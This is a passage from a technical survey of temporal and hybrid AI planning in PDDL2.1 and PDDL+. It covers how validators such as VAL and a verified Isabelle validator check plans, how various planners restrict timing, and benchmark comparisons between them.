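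One of their examples has two fluents, x and y, both initially 0. One action adds 1 to x if x is at most 1 and at most 0.3y. The other adds 0.5x to y if y is at most x. The first action requires x to be at most 1, so x cannot exceed 2. The second action therefore starts with y at most 2 and adds at most 1, so y cannot exceed 3. Because y is at most 3, the first action requires x to be at most 0.9, which lowers the bound on x to 1.9 and the bound on y to 2.85. The bounds keep falling towards 20/11 and 30/11 without reaching them. The algorithm can stop after any round, because every intermediate result is a valid bound.

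If no state within the bounds satisfies the goal, the problem has no solution. Checking this takes polynomial time, but it misses many unsolvable problems. In the example, the goal is for y to reach 2, which the bound of 30/11 (about 2.73) does not exclude. Working through the possible actions shows that x can only reach 1 and y only 1.5, so no plan exists. The bounds are too loose because they limit each fluent separately, without accounting for which values occur together.

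Kuroiwa and colleagues added their bounds to a planner that searches for optimal plans, and gave it 30 minutes for each of 416 problems from 15 domains. It solved 179 problems with the bounds and 172 without them. A version that also rounds up fractional estimates of how many actions are still needed solved 184 with the bounds and 177 without. Calculating the bounds took less than 0.1 seconds in all domains but one. In the first comparison, all the additional solutions came from three domains, including a sailing domain where the planner solved 7 of 20 problems instead of 4. The bounds also reduced search effort in most other domains, but not enough to solve more problems.

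Inferred bounds can miss limits that the matrix test detects, and vice versa. In the workshop with two planks per log, `sell` has no upper limit on coins, so the inferred bound on coins is infinite even though the total value of the stock never changes. In the battery example, the matrix test classifies charging as a pump because it doesn't account for the conditions that stop charging.

The fixed total also matters during search. Many planners estimate the distance to a goal by ignoring decreases. In such an estimate, a workshop with 2 coins still has them after buying a log, so it can seem to gain coins without limit and reach 10. Coles and colleagues instead count how often each action occurs, ignoring order, and require every quantity to balance. For the workshop, the resulting equations have no solution for any goal above 2 coins.

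## What plan validators check

A plan validator accepts the 5,000-action plan that turns the workshop's 2 coins into 1,002, because each action has the stock it needs and the goal holds at the end. The validator checks the plan only against the model, so it cannot detect that the model leaves out wages and customers. Its result also depends on how its programmers interpreted the language definition. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) similarly argue in *VAL* that a proof that a planner returns only valid plans establishes validity only under its developers' own version of the rules.

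VAL was written for the 2002 planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. It was also meant to explain the planning language. Few people read a formal semantics in detail, but anyone can run a plan through VAL, see where it fails and get advice on repairing it.

### How VAL checks a plan

For a PDDL2.1 plan without continuous change, VAL only has to go through the actions in the plan. A PDDL+ plan does not list its events, so VAL has to find them. According to the two papers that Howey and colleagues published on VAL in 2004, the procedure is roughly as follows:

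1. Put the starts and ends of all actions in order of time. Treat those closer together than a set tolerance as one happening, and reject the plan if any two of them conflict.
2. From the current state, work out how each changing number depends on time until the next happening.
3. Find the earliest time in this interval at which an event becomes due.
4. If there is one, check the `over all` conditions up to that time, update the numbers and apply the event, along with any further events that it sets off at once. Then return to step 2 for the rest of the interval.
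5. If there is none, check the `over all` conditions for the rest of the interval, update the numbers and apply the actions of the next happening.
6. After the last action, continue until no more events occur, and then check the goal.

Suppose a bath holds 100 litres. The action `tap-on` starts a flow of 10 litres a minute, and `tap-off` stops it. The event `flood` occurs if the bath is full while water is flowing. It wets the floor and stops the flow. The goal is at least 90 litres in the bath and a dry floor.

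If the plan turns the tap on at minute 1 and off at minute 12, the volume at time t while the tap runs is 10(t − 1). VAL solves 10(t − 1) = 100 and finds that the flood occurs at minute 11, before the next action. It sets the volume to 100 and applies the event. Nothing else happens until minute 12, so the floor stays wet and the plan fails. If `tap-off` is at 10.5 instead, the bath holds 95 litres and the plan is valid.

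Conditions that must hold throughout an action need the same kind of calculation. One of Howey and colleagues' examples is the condition t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 between times 0 and 3. The expression is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but it is negative between about 0.34 and 1.31, so checking the end points is not enough. If a condition contains "or", VAL works out when each alternative holds and whether the alternatives together cover the whole interval.

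These calculations are feasible only for some kinds of change. Howey and colleagues prove that every numeric fluent changes as a polynomial in time if no fluent's rate of change depends on the fluent itself, directly or through others, and no rate requires dividing by a changing fluent. The bath and the bouncing ball meet these conditions, but a cooling cup of coffee does not, because it cools faster the hotter it is and so its temperature falls exponentially.

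A large number of possible events can also be a problem for a validator. In an example from Howey and colleagues' paper on events, a lit match in a kitchen with a gas leak causes an explosion. With 5 kitchens and 362 matches, there are 1,810 ground events. VAL checks only the events that involve something that has just changed, so it checks 5 after the agent lights one match, but 362 after a gas leak in one kitchen.

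### When rounding changes the result

VAL's tolerance is a setting, which the paper on events gives as 0.01. It applies to actions, and grouping actions by tolerance creates another loophole. Suppose a plan contains an unrelated action at 1.000, `pick-up` at 1.006 and `pocket` at 1.012. VAL's developers reported in 2005 that the program executes the first two actions together and never compares the third with the second. It therefore accepts `pick-up` and `pocket`, even though they conflict and are only 0.006 apart. Without the unrelated action, VAL would group them together and reject the plan. The developers called this behaviour unsatisfactory.

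The tolerance does not apply to events, but small errors in their calculated times still matter when a value only just reaches a threshold. Suppose a drone's height is (t − 5)² metres, so it touches the ground only at time 5, and an event `touchdown` occurs when the height is 0 or less. If VAL calculates the lowest height as a millionth of a millimetre above 0, the event never occurs, and every fact that depends on it is wrong from then on. Howey and colleagues add that the difference between "less than" and "at most" becomes meaningless at such points.

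The same problem affects whether an event can happen again. VAL lets an event repeat only after its condition has been false for a time, but when a condition has just become true, a small change in value can usually make it false again. A tiny error in the volume of an empty tank could therefore make VAL treat the tank as no longer empty, and then as having run dry a second time.

An action at the exact time of an event is another borderline case. Step 3 searches an interval that includes its start but not its end. If the plan turns the tap off at exactly minute 11, VAL finds no flood before the action, and the action stops the flow. VAL therefore accepts the plan, with the bath full and the floor dry. Fox and Long's hybrid automaton puts the event before the action, so the floor gets wet and the plan fails. VAL also rejects the plan if rounding makes it calculate the flood at 10.999999 instead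 of 11.

### When to check the goal

In PDDL2.1, the goal has to hold after the last action, but events can undo it later. Suppose a plan turns the tap on at minute 1, adds soap at minute 10.5, and never turns the tap off. Just after the last action, the bath holds 95 litres and the floor is dry, but half a minute later the bath floods. VAL rejects this plan because it checks the goal only after the last event.

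Howey and colleagues acknowledge the opposite view, that a plan has usefully achieved its goal if the event that undoes the goal comes long afterwards. They also describe models in which the question does not arise because continuous change happens only inside durative actions. The change stops when the last action ends, and nothing can happen after that.

If processes run in the background instead, there may be no last event. The thermostat with two thresholds works as intended, but it switches the heater every few hours forever. Taken literally, VAL's rule then gives no time at which to check the goal, although the model has no Zeno behaviour. Percassi and colleagues add an explicit end time to every plan, which solves this.

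### A validator with a proof

VAL is a C++ program whose code is hard to compare with the definition of the language. Abdulaziz and Koller wrote a validator for temporal plans and proved in Isabelle/HOL that it accepts a plan if and only if the plan is valid under their short definition.

The validation algorithm was first written in terms of mathematical sets and proved to match the definition. The sets were then replaced with efficient data structures, and Isabelle generated the executable program. The proof does not cover the code that reads PDDL files, so users still have to trust the parser.

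The validator calculates with exact fractions, so an action that starts at 0.1 and lasts 0.2 ends at exactly 0.3. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly more than 0.3, so the action would appear to end just after another action starts at 0.3. A validator without a tolerance would not count the two events as simultaneous and would miss a conflict between them.

Abdulaziz and Koller's verified validator uses no tolerance, which they present as an improvement on Fox and Long, who considered one necessary because times such as √2 can arise when numbers change continuously. The verified validator supports neither numeric effects nor continuous change, so it does not face this problem.

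Abdulaziz and Koller compared their verified validator with VAL on plans that two planners had produced for the domains of the 2014 planning competition. The verdicts always matched. The verified validator was always slower than VAL but never took more than a second. The comparison found no error in VAL, but plans that planners generate for standard problems rarely contain the borderline cases in which validators' verdicts might differ.

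The work revealed choices in the language definition. Fox and Long check `over all` conditions halfway between happenings, and Abdulaziz and Koller show that any point in between works equally well. PDDL lets a modeller declare that an object is either a car or a boat, but it is unclear whether such an object can fill a parameter that accepts either a car or a plane. Abdulaziz and Koller's validator does not allow it, because the object might be a boat. Their definition also lets actions start at time 0, which Fox and Long's forbids.

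The printed definition also has a gap, because it requires an action's `over all` condition to hold only in the state before each happening strictly inside the action. For an action from time 2 to time 6, with another happening at time 3, it checks the state between 2 and 3 but not the state between 3 and 6. Wang and Abdulaziz give a corrected version that includes the end of the action. The Isabelle version presumably does too, since otherwise the proof that the short definition agrees with the midpoint checks would fail.

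### Proving that no plan exists

A validator can check a plan as evidence that a problem has a solution, but a planner that reports that no plan exists usually provides nothing to check. Evidence of unsolvability can also be exponentially longer than the problem description.

Wang and Abdulaziz translate a planning problem into a network of timed automata, with one automaton for each ground action. TChecker, an existing program for analysing timed automata, searches for a run that reaches the goal. If it finds none, it produces a certificate describing the states it explored. A second program, which other researchers had already proved correct in Isabelle, checks the certificate, so errors in TChecker cannot lead to a false result. Users still have to trust the parser and the program that generates the ground actions.

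Wang and Abdulaziz had to prove only that every valid plan corresponds to a run of the network, so if no run reaches the goal, no valid plan exists. The network also has runs that correspond to no valid plan, because it checks numeric `over all` conditions only at the start and end of an action. As a result, the software may fail to certify an unsolvable problem, but it never certifies a solvable one as unsolvable.

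The guarantee depends on their definition of a valid plan, which bans an action from overlapping with itself to keep planning decidable. The translation also builds in this ban, because each action has a single automaton that cannot restart while it is running. A certificate that the factory with three unnamed presses cannot make 12 parts in an hour would therefore be correct under their definition, but not under Fox and Long's.

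The program also needs a finite range for every numeric fluent, and it accepts only whole numbers. Kuroiwa and colleagues' algorithm starts with infinite bounds and tightens them, whereas this program starts with each fluent's initial value and widens the range until no action can take the fluent outside it. To finish in few rounds, it rounds each new limit up to the next constant in the model. For the battery that starts at 20 and gains 30 units from a normal charge, the upper limit rises to 50, is rounded up to 70, and then reaches 100. A count of lit matches gets an infinite limit because no action checks it, even though the agent can light each match only once.

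In tests on 397 unsolvable problems, with 30 minutes for each, the software certified 75 as unsolvable. Five methods whose results are not verified proved between 2 and 146 of the same problems unsolvable. Some of the hardest cases for the software are easy for people. For example, if a match burns for 5 seconds and mending a fuse takes 2, one match gives enough light to mend only two fuses one after another. The software certified only 3 of the 9 problems of this kind because it explores the different orders of mending instead of using this limit.

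The definitions, programs and proofs total 43,000 lines. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 99% of the 15,800 lines that deal with numeric fluents. Isabelle checks every proof step the same way, whoever wrote it, so a reader judging the result can concentrate on the definitions and the theorem statement.

### Turning validation into planning

A program built to solve logical formulas can also validate plans. In 2017, Cimatti, Micheli and Roveri published a method that combines a problem and a candidate plan into one formula, which has a solution if and only if the plan is valid. Abdulaziz and Koller object that users then have to trust both the translation and the solver.

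For PDDL+, Percassi, Scala and Vallati proposed in 2022 to turn validation into a planning problem. The basic idea is to leave the planner only one possible course of action. For example, the modeller can add a clock and a counter, `step`, to the bath model, and replace the general action `tap-off` with one for the second entry of the plan:

```
(:action entry-2-tap-off
 :parameters ()
 :precondition (and (= (step) 1) (= (clock) 10.5))
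 :effect (and (assign (step) 2) (assign (flow) 0)))
```

The new goal requires the old goal to hold, `step` to equal 2 and the clock to show a fixed final time. The planner can turn the tap off only at 10.5 and only after the first entry. If it misses that moment, it can never reach the goal. The processes and events are unchanged, so the new problem has a solution if and only if the original plan is valid. Removing the clock condition from one action turns the problem into a repair task, in which the planner looks for a better time for that action.

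This approach needs no separate event simulator, but its result depends on how the planner handles events. Nyx would miss the same events during validation as it does during planning. Fixed time steps also exclude some plans from the check, such as a plan with an action at time 10.51 when the step is 0.02.

### Plans that survive small delays

All these tools judge a plan at its exact times. *Robustness* is the stricter requirement that similar plans with slightly different times must also work. The idea comes from work on timed automata that Gupta, Henzinger and Jagadeesan published in 1997. Fox and Long considered it for PDDL2.1 but set it aside as intractable. VAL's developers later made it practical by testing a random sample of nearby plans instead of all of them. Their extended version of VAL shifts the time of each action at random within a limit, validates the result and repeats this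 many times.

If 459 samples in a row are valid, a user can be 99% confident that the plan works more than 99% of the time. If the true chance of success were 99% or less, the chance of 459 successes in a row would be at most 0.99⁴⁵⁹, which is just under 1%.

In one experiment, nine actions had to happen near alternating peaks and troughs of a temperature curve, and each could be up to √10, or about 3.16, time units early or late. With random shifts of up to 4 units, 122 of 1,000 samples were valid. Uniform shifts would give about the same result, since each action would stay within its limits with probability 3.16/4, or 0.79, and 0.79⁹ is about 0.12. VAL also searched for the largest shift that kept the plan valid and found 3.159, very close to the exact value.

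The developers also tested a ZenoTravel plan from the 2002 competition, which kept conflicting actions 0.001 apart. When they shifted start times and durations by up to 0.001, only 43% of the samples were valid. In a typical failure, a passenger was due to finish boarding at 0.302 and the plane was due to leave at 0.303, so a slight delay in boarding meant that the plane left before the passenger was on board.

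This result depends on how an executor would behave. Independent shifts represent a plane that departs on schedule even if passengers are still boarding. If the crew waits for them, the delay does no harm. *An Approach to Quantify Plans Robustness in Real-World Applications* also relaxes the goal, because plans for urban traffic or underwater exploration often only need to reach an acceptable region. Almost any shift makes a plan fail if a bath must contain exactly 95 litres, but if 94 to 96 litres are acceptable, the plan tolerates shifts of up to 0.05 minutes in each tap action.

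Random shifts can also miss problems that the ordinary conflict rules catch. The developers point out that ten simultaneous actions might work in every order except one. Random tests would almost never find that one among the 3,628,800 possible orders, whereas VAL's conflict check rejects the plan immediately. They considered such a small risk acceptable in many cases.

Requiring robustness rules out plans that need perfect timing, such as one that collects coins with 499 actions that exactly fill 5 seconds. A plan that exploits something the model leaves out can still be robust. For example, the 35-hour flight has refuelling stops 9 hours apart and enough fuel for 10 hours, so it remains valid even if every action is up to half an hour early or late.

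### Five plans under four checks

The table applies these checks to one plan for each of five earlier examples:

- **Packed coins:** the agent collects 300 coins by the light of one match, with conflicting actions 0.0083 seconds apart.
- **Stacked recharges:** a hundred copies of the first `recharge` action start 0.02 hours apart, and the goal is 500 units of energy.
- **Thermostat:** an action at hour 7 requires a temperature of at least 30 degrees, and the thermostat has a single threshold at 20.
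- **Bouncing ball:** the agent switches on a lamp at time 4, after the ball's Zeno time.
- **Trading cycle:** the workshop performs one action per second until it has 1,002 coins.

The table's entries for the translation use time steps of 0.01 and the rule from Percassi and colleagues' 2021 translation that an event occurring more than once at the same instant is an error. The random shifts are at most 0.01 time units and apply only to planned start times.

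| Plan | VAL, tolerance 0.01 | Abdulaziz and Koller | Translation into planning | VAL with random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packed coins | reject: gaps too small | accept: any positive gap is enough | not covered: times fall between steps | reject: shifts change the order |
| Stacked recharges | accept: additions do not conflict | not covered: numbers | not covered: durative actions | accept: the order does not matter |
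| Thermostat | accept: the heater stays on | not covered: events | reject: an event repeats | accept: the heater stays on |
| Bouncing ball | no answer: endless events | not covered: events | accept: finitely many steps | no answer: endless events |
| Trading cycle | accept: every trade is possible | not covered: numbers | accept: every trade is possible | accept: trades stay in order |

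## What planners rule out during search

A validator receives a plan with its times already filled in, but a planner has to choose them from infinitely many possibilities, so every planner restricts the choice. A planner may require a minimum gap between actions, keep only one record for each running action, or let time advance only in steps. These restrictions close some loopholes, often without being stated as rules about which plans are valid, but they also exclude some plans that would work.

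### Gaps between unknown times

A planner can leave the times open and collect constraints on them. Younes and Simmons (2003), in *VHPOP*, describe a planner of this kind, which took part in the 2002 competition. VHPOP starts from the goal and adds actions until something supplies every condition. If another action could delete a fact between the action that supplies it and the one that needs it, VHPOP moves the deleting action before or after both. It records durations and orderings in a *simple temporal network*, a set of limits on the differences between pairs of times. For a rover that charges for 4 hours and then drives for 3, such a network with ε-separation looks like this:

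```
charge-end  − charge-start  =  4
drive-end   − drive-start   =  3
drive-start − charge-end    ≥  ε
```

A shortest-path calculation shows whether the constraints have a solution and finds the earliest time for each action. If charging starts at time 1, the drive ends at 8 + ε. If the last line required only a gap greater than 0, the drive would have no earliest end time, so a planner that prints earliest times would have to choose a specific gap.

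The value of ε also limits the search. With ε = 0.01 seconds, the network for collecting 300 coins by the light of one match has no solution, because the gaps add up to more than the 5 seconds the match burns. The planner rejects this plan even if the agent is a machine that can act at intervals of 8 milliseconds.

The network does not prevent an action from overlapping with itself, because each copy of the action in the plan has its own start and end times. A hundred copies of the recharge action add a hundred pairs of times, and no constraint separates the copies unless they conflict.

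### A plan as one formula

*Planning for Hybrid Systems via Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Cashmore, Magazzeni and Zehtabi, 2020) describes SMTPlan, a planner that writes the whole planning problem as a formula and passes it to a solver that handles both logic and arithmetic. SMTPlan starts with two happenings. The formula contains a copy of every fact and number for each happening, a yes-or-no variable for every action, and the unknown times. If the formula has no solution, SMTPlan adds a happening and tries again.

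In the main example, a robot holds a ball 10 metres above the floor. It has to release the ball and catch it at a height between 5 and 5.1 metres, after at least one bounce. SMTPlan finds a solution with three happenings: the release at 0 seconds, the bounce at 1.4285 and the catch at 1.8504. The plan lists only the release and the catch.

Neighbouring happenings, including those for events, must be at least ε apart (0.001 in the examples), whether or not their actions conflict. The formula also forbids any event from becoming due between happenings, so every event must occur at a happening, either its own or a shared one. The thermostat with two thresholds switches the heater twice every three hours, so a 30-day plan needs about 480 happenings, even if it contains only one action.

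For the ball that loses half its speed at each bounce, the twelfth impact comes less than 0.001 seconds after the eleventh, so no formula of any length can get past the eleventh. If the goal requires switching on a lamp at time 4, SMTPlan keeps adding happenings until it runs out of time or memory, and never reports that the problem has no plan.

Within a happening, the formula has one layer of facts and numbers for each step of an event cascade. The user fixes the number of steps in advance. Cashmore and colleagues allow two steps in all their experiments, which is enough for the longest chain without a cycle in their test domains. The register machine that moves 2 from one register to another would need nine steps.

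According to the paper, SMTPlan finds no plan if a cascade is longer than the limit. The printed constraints guarantee this only if another happening follows, because they ban pending events only in the intervals between happenings. Suppose the limit is two events, the goal is x = 2, and the last action of a plan sets x to 0, which triggers the three events from the earlier example that raise x step by step to 3. The plan should fail because the cascade ends at 3, but the formula stops after two events, finds that x = 2 and accepts the plan. VAL, which Cashmore and colleagues use to check their ball plan, would catch this mistake.

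The formula also rules out self-overlap, without an explicit constraint against it. Each durative action has one variable for the time it still has to run. Starting a 10-hour recharge sets this variable to 10, and an hour later it must be 9. A second copy starting then would need it to be 10, so no solution can contain both. SMTPlan therefore rules out the hundred stacked charges, but also the plan in which three unnamed presses work at once.

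SMTPlan searches for a plan with few happenings and does not try to make the gaps between them small, so the plan may take longer than necessary. In another example, a person on the way to a pub withdraws cash twice from the same machine. The plan leaves 2 seconds between the withdrawals, although 0.001 would be enough, because the solver may use any gap of at least ε.

### One clock for each action

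Other planners explicitly ban self-overlap. Panjkovic and colleagues use this ban to build two methods that always finish, even if the problem has no plan. One translates the problem into a finite machine with clocks and uses a model checker, a program that explores every possible behaviour of such a machine. The other is a heuristic search, which uses estimates of the distance to the goal to decide what to try next.

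The search stores times in *difference bound matrices*, which set an upper limit on the difference between every two clocks. A single entry might record that a drive started at most 4 hours after charging began, which covers infinitely many exact start times. The ban keeps the number of clocks fixed, so the search can group all clock values into finitely many cases, check them all and report when no plan exists.

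The heuristic search recognised unsolvable problems far better than existing planners and remained competitive on problems that have plans, so a planner that can prove no plan exists need not be slow at finding plans. Like Wang and Abdulaziz's certificates, such a proof covers only plans without self-overlap.

### Time in fixed steps

Many PDDL+ planners let time advance only in steps of a fixed length δ. Actions can occur only at multiples of δ, and the planner checks for events only at those times. Any finite stretch of time then has finitely many steps, so events at ever shorter intervals cannot prevent time from advancing.

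Percassi and colleagues define this version of PDDL+ precisely. At each step, a number changes by its current rate times the step length δ, which approximates continuous change. A car that accelerates from rest at 1 m/s² travels 50 metres in 10 seconds, but the calculated distance is 45 metres with steps of 1 second and 49.5 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds.

Their definition includes no states between steps, which creates a new loophole. One of their test domains, Overtaking-Car, has a road with two lanes. A crash event occurs if two cars in the same lane are closer than a critical distance. Suppose this distance is 5 metres, and a car at 30 m/s is 8 metres behind one at 10 m/s. One second later, it is 12 metres ahead. If δ is 1 second, the cars are never closer than 5 metres at any step, so the faster car passes through the slower one without a crash. In continuous time, they are too close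 for half a second, so any step shorter than that reveals the crash, but a greater difference in speed would require a shorter step.

Discrete time also does not guarantee a gap between conflicting actions. Percassi and colleagues note that PDDL+ requires such a gap, but they allow actions to share an instant in a fixed order. Unless the modeller prevents it, the agent in the basement can pick up and pocket a thousand coins in one time step.

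Some plans are impossible with any fixed time step δ. Percassi and colleagues describe a car that has to raise a flag after half a metre and again after 1 metre. Accelerating from rest at 1 m/s², it reaches these points after 1 second and √2 seconds. No δ divides both times into a whole number of steps, so no plan with a fixed step can raise the flag at exactly these times.

A long step δ makes the search easier, but the model may diverge too far from reality. Percassi and colleagues suggest searching for a plan with a long step and checking it with a much shorter one. A check with steps of 0.1 seconds would find the crash above. But even a very short step does not guarantee that the plan is valid in continuous time.

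### Waiting as an action

When time advances in steps, a planner can treat waiting as one more action. Percassi and colleagues use this idea to translate PDDL+ problems into numeric planning problems, so that planners that don't support time can solve them. Their two translations treat processes differently.

The *exponential translation* has a single waiting action with a separate effect for every combination of active processes. Suppose a tap adds 10 litres of water to a bath every minute and a leak removes 2. With a step of one minute, the action is:

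```
(:action wait
 :parameters ()
 :precondition ()
 :effect (and
   (when (and (tap-on) (not (leaking))) (increase (volume) 10))
   (when (and (not (tap-on)) (leaking)) (decrease (volume) 2))
   (when (and (tap-on) (leaking))       (increase (volume) 8))))
```

The tap and the leak cannot have one effect each, because the translation's target language does not allow an action to change the same number twice. The translation instead needs a separate effect for each combination of processes, so two processes require three effects, 10 require 1,023, and 34 require about 17 billion. SMTPlan avoids this growth because its formula adds up the contributions of the processes. Cashmore and colleagues report the same problem for dReach, a solver-based planner whose input has to list each combination. The dReach files for a generator with one, two, three and four refuelling tanks have 91, 328, 1,350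 and 5,762 lines.

The *polynomial translation* splits each step of waiting into many small actions. The first copies every number and blocks all ordinary actions. Each effect of each process then has its own action, which reads the copies and changes the originals. When all of these have run, a final action lifts the block. The copies make the order of the effects irrelevant. If a car has a speed of 10 and an acceleration of 2, its position must rise by 10 in the next step. Without the copies, it would rise by 12 if the planner updated the speed first. The translation makes plans longer, because 34 processes with one effect each need 36 actions per time step, while the exponential translation needs one.

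Both translations handle events in the same way. After every ordinary action and every time step, the planner must use a special action that checks all events, applies the effects of those that are due, and marks them. It must repeat this action until no unmarked event is due, and can do nothing else in the meantime. Events therefore remain compulsory, although the planner now carries them out. In the example where x rises from 0 to 3, the planner uses the special action four times, three times to apply an event and once to confirm that the cascade has ended. The marks make it possible to detect a repeated event, which the translation treats as an error.

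A program can often establish in advance that no event in a model can trigger another, in which case a single check for events is enough. Percassi and colleagues tested this shortcut on 90 problems from six domains, including robot manipulation and traffic lights, using the numeric planner Metric-FF with a step of 1 and a limit of 15 minutes per problem. With the polynomial translation, Metric-FF solved 51 problems without the shortcut and 83 with it. Without the shortcut, the planner apparently spent most of its time looking for cascades of events that could not happen.

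| Planner | Problems solved (of 90) |
|---|---|
| Metric-FF, polynomial translation | 83 |
| ENHSP | 68 |
| Metric-FF, exponential translation | 54 |
| DiNo | 47 |
| SMTPlan | 47 |
| UPMurphi | 33 |

The exponential translation ran out of memory on every robot problem and on 6 of the 10 traffic problems. In the rover domain, which has only about four processes, it was roughly four times as fast as the polynomial translation.

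The comparison with SMTPlan needs some caution because SMTPlan works in continuous time and the other planners used time steps of 1, so they were not solving the same problems. For example, SMTPlan solved none of the 20 overtaking problems and Metric-FF solved 18, but a time step of 1 can hide collisions that SMTPlan is designed to prevent.

### Steps that end at a threshold

The planner FS+, by Ramirez and colleagues, also has a waiting action, but its length can vary up to a maximum set by the user. During a wait, FS+ calculates the continuous change in much shorter simulation steps. If the condition of some process becomes true or false, FS+ ends the wait at that moment and can choose new actions. Because the simulation steps are separate from the waits, FS+ can make few decisions and still track the system closely.

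In one example, a boat has to reach a goal area in changing winds, and the maximum wait is 100 seconds. The plan turns the rudder at 0, 100, 500 and 600 seconds, all multiples of 100. At 2,030 seconds, FS+ detects a threshold, so the wait ends early and the boat turns. The boat straightens its rudder 100 seconds later and reaches the goal at 2,430 seconds. FS+ found this plan in 0.32 seconds.

FS+ has no PDDL+ events, which rules out event cascades. The modeller instead prevents crashes with a constraint that must hold at all times, such as a minimum distance between cars in the same lane. FS+ checks constraints during the simulation, so a maximum wait of 1 second does not allow one car to pass through another. But the planner can act only at the end of a wait. If a good plan needs a turn at 150 seconds and no threshold is reached at that time, FS+ cannot find it with waits of 100 seconds.

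### From durative actions to processes

Fox and Long observed in 2006 that PDDL+ can express durative actions with processes and events. Micheli and colleagues developed this into a complete translation, with proofs and experiments, for numeric problems without continuous change. They combine several of the restrictions above: a flag and a clock for each action, time in fixed steps, and a separate mechanism that keeps conflicting actions apart.

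An action with a fixed duration becomes an action, a process and an event. For the simple recharge action that lasts 10 hours and adds 5 units of energy, with names changed, they look like this:

```
(:action start-recharge
 :parameters ()
 :precondition (and (ok) (not (charging)))
 :effect (and (charging) (assign (clock) 0)
              (increase (open) 1)))

(:process run-recharge
 :parameters ()
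 :precondition (and (ok) (charging))
 :effect (increase (clock) (* #t 1)))

(:event end-recharge
 :parameters ()
 :precondition (and (ok) (charging) (= (clock) 10) (= (gc) 0)
                    (energy-unread) (energy-unassigned))
 :effect (and (not (charging)) (decrease (open) 1)
              (increase (energy) 5)
              (not (energy-unincreased))))
```

The flag `charging` prevents a second copy from starting. The fluent `open` counts actions that have started but not ended, and the goal requires it to be 0. If something prevents `end-recharge` from occurring at exactly hour 10, the action can never end and the plan fails. If the planner can choose an action's duration, a second action replaces the event. This second action is available only while the clock is within the allowed range, and another event marks the plan as failed if the clock passes the upper limit.

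The fact `ok` records that nothing has gone wrong. Every action and the goal require it. If the `over all` condition of a running action is false, an event deletes `ok`, and nothing can restore it.

The remaining facts act as locks. Each fluent has three, which record whether an action or event has already read, assigned or increased it at the current instant.

| To do this to a fluent | no other action at this instant may have |
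|---|---|
| read it | assigned or increased it |
| assign it | read, assigned or increased it |
| increase it | read or assigned it |

The locks are necessary because discrete PDDL+ lets conflicting actions follow one another at the same instant. When time advances, an event resets all locks, and the condition that `gc` is 0 makes the end of an action wait for this reset. Suppose an event ends the rover's charging at time 5, increases the energy level and sets a lock. The start of the drive has to read the energy level, so it must wait for the next step. With δ = 0.01, the drive starts at 5.01 and ends at 8.01, the same as under ε-separation with ε = 0.01.

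The locks are slightly stricter than PDDL2.1 because they treat making a fact true as an assignment. If two people switch on two lamps and both actions add the fact `light`, Fox and Long allow the actions to happen at the same instant, but in the translation one person has to wait a step.

### How small the step must be

Micheli and colleagues prove that every plan for the translated problem gives a valid plan for the original one. They also prove that every valid temporal plan has a corresponding plan in the translated problem for some time step δ. Plan times are fractions, so some step always divides all of them. For a rover plan with happenings at 1, 5, 5.001 and 8.001, a step of 0.001 works, and the plan takes 8,001 steps. If the drive starts at 5.5 instead, the happenings are at 1, 5, 5.5 and 8.5, and a step of 0.5 gives a plan of 17 steps.

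The proof derives the step δ from a given plan, but a planner needs δ before it has a plan. With a step of 0.01 seconds, it cannot find a plan to collect 300 coins by the light of one match, although a step of 5/601 seconds would work. The step also has to divide every fixed duration. If an action lasts 0.75 hours and the step is 0.5 hours, the clock goes from 0.5 to 1 and never equals 0.75, so the action cannot end. A planner that finds no plan with one step size can try a smaller one, but no number of failures proves that the problem has no plan. The methods of Panjkovic and colleagues can prove that no plan exists because they do not divide time into steps.

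The result also appears to need an exception for actions that support each other. Suppose two people each lean a plank against the other's. Starting `lean-a` makes `a-upright` true, and starting `lean-b` makes `b-upright` true. Each action has an `over all` condition that the other plank is upright, but no such `at start` condition. In PDDL2.1, both actions can start at the same instant, because they do not conflict and both planks are upright afterwards. In the translation, one start happens after the other, and events can follow each one. If `lean-a` starts first, plank b is not yet upright, so the event that checks the `over all` condition deletes `ok`. The other order fails in the same way, and a smaller δ does not help. The proof assumes that the order of simultaneous actions is arbitrary, which is not the case here. Checking `over all` conditions only after all the actions at an instant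 would fix this.

### Results against temporal planners

Micheli and colleagues tested the translation on 20 problems from each of four domains in which actions have to overlap. In MatchCellar, people mend fuses by the light of matches. In a plant-watering domain, one agent can pour water only while another opens the tap. In a sailing domain, boats have to reach people before a deadline. The fourth, MAJSP, has effects that occur after a set delay. The planner ENHSP solved the translated problems with two search methods, and six temporal planners worked on the original versions. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem.

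| Planner | MatchCellar | MAJSP | Plant watering | Sailing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, ENHSP with weighted A* | 12 | 19 | 16 | 20 | 67 |
| ARIES | 20 | 18 | 15 | 6 | 59 |
| Translation, ENHSP with greedy search | 7 | 20 | 20 | 11 | 58 |
| TAMER | 7 | 20 | 12 | 3 | 42 |
| OPTIC | 9 | not supported | 20 | 7 | 36 |
| TFLAP | 20 | not supported | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| Patty | 4 | not supported | 13 | 2 | 19 |
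| NextFLAP | 2 | not supported | 0 | 7 | 9 |

The totals count an unsupported domain as 20 failures. Without MAJSP, the best version of the translation solved 48 of 60 problems, ARIES 41 and OPTIC 36. The translation did best in the sailing domain, which combines numbers with deadlines. In MatchCellar, which has no numbers, ARIES and TFLAP solved every problem. Micheli and colleagues created the plant-watering and sailing domains by adding time limits and overlaps to existing numeric ones, so these results show how the method performs on the kind of problem it was built for. The researchers do not report the value of δ, although a long step makes the search easier and rules out more plans.

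### Plans on which tools disagree

These experiments count the problems that each planner solves under its own rules, without checking whether other tools would accept the plans. Documented cases of one tool rejecting another's plan are hard to find, but some disagreements follow directly from the rules. VAL accepts the plan that turns off the tap at exactly the moment the bath is full, while SMTPlan cannot produce it because the flood and the action conflict. In the translations by Percassi and colleagues, the flood happens first and the floor gets wet.

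VAL would reject each plan in the table, with its usual tolerance of 0.01.

| Plan | Planner that could return it | Why VAL rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| A fast car passes through a slow one | Metric-FF with a translation and steps of 1 second | The crash occurs between steps |
| All the coins at one instant | Metric-FF with a translation | Conflicting actions share a happening |
| 300 coins with gaps of 0.0083 seconds | SMTPlan with ε = 0.001 | The gaps are below the tolerance |
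| The goal holds only midway through the last cascade | SMTPlan, going by its printed constraints | The goal is false after the last event |
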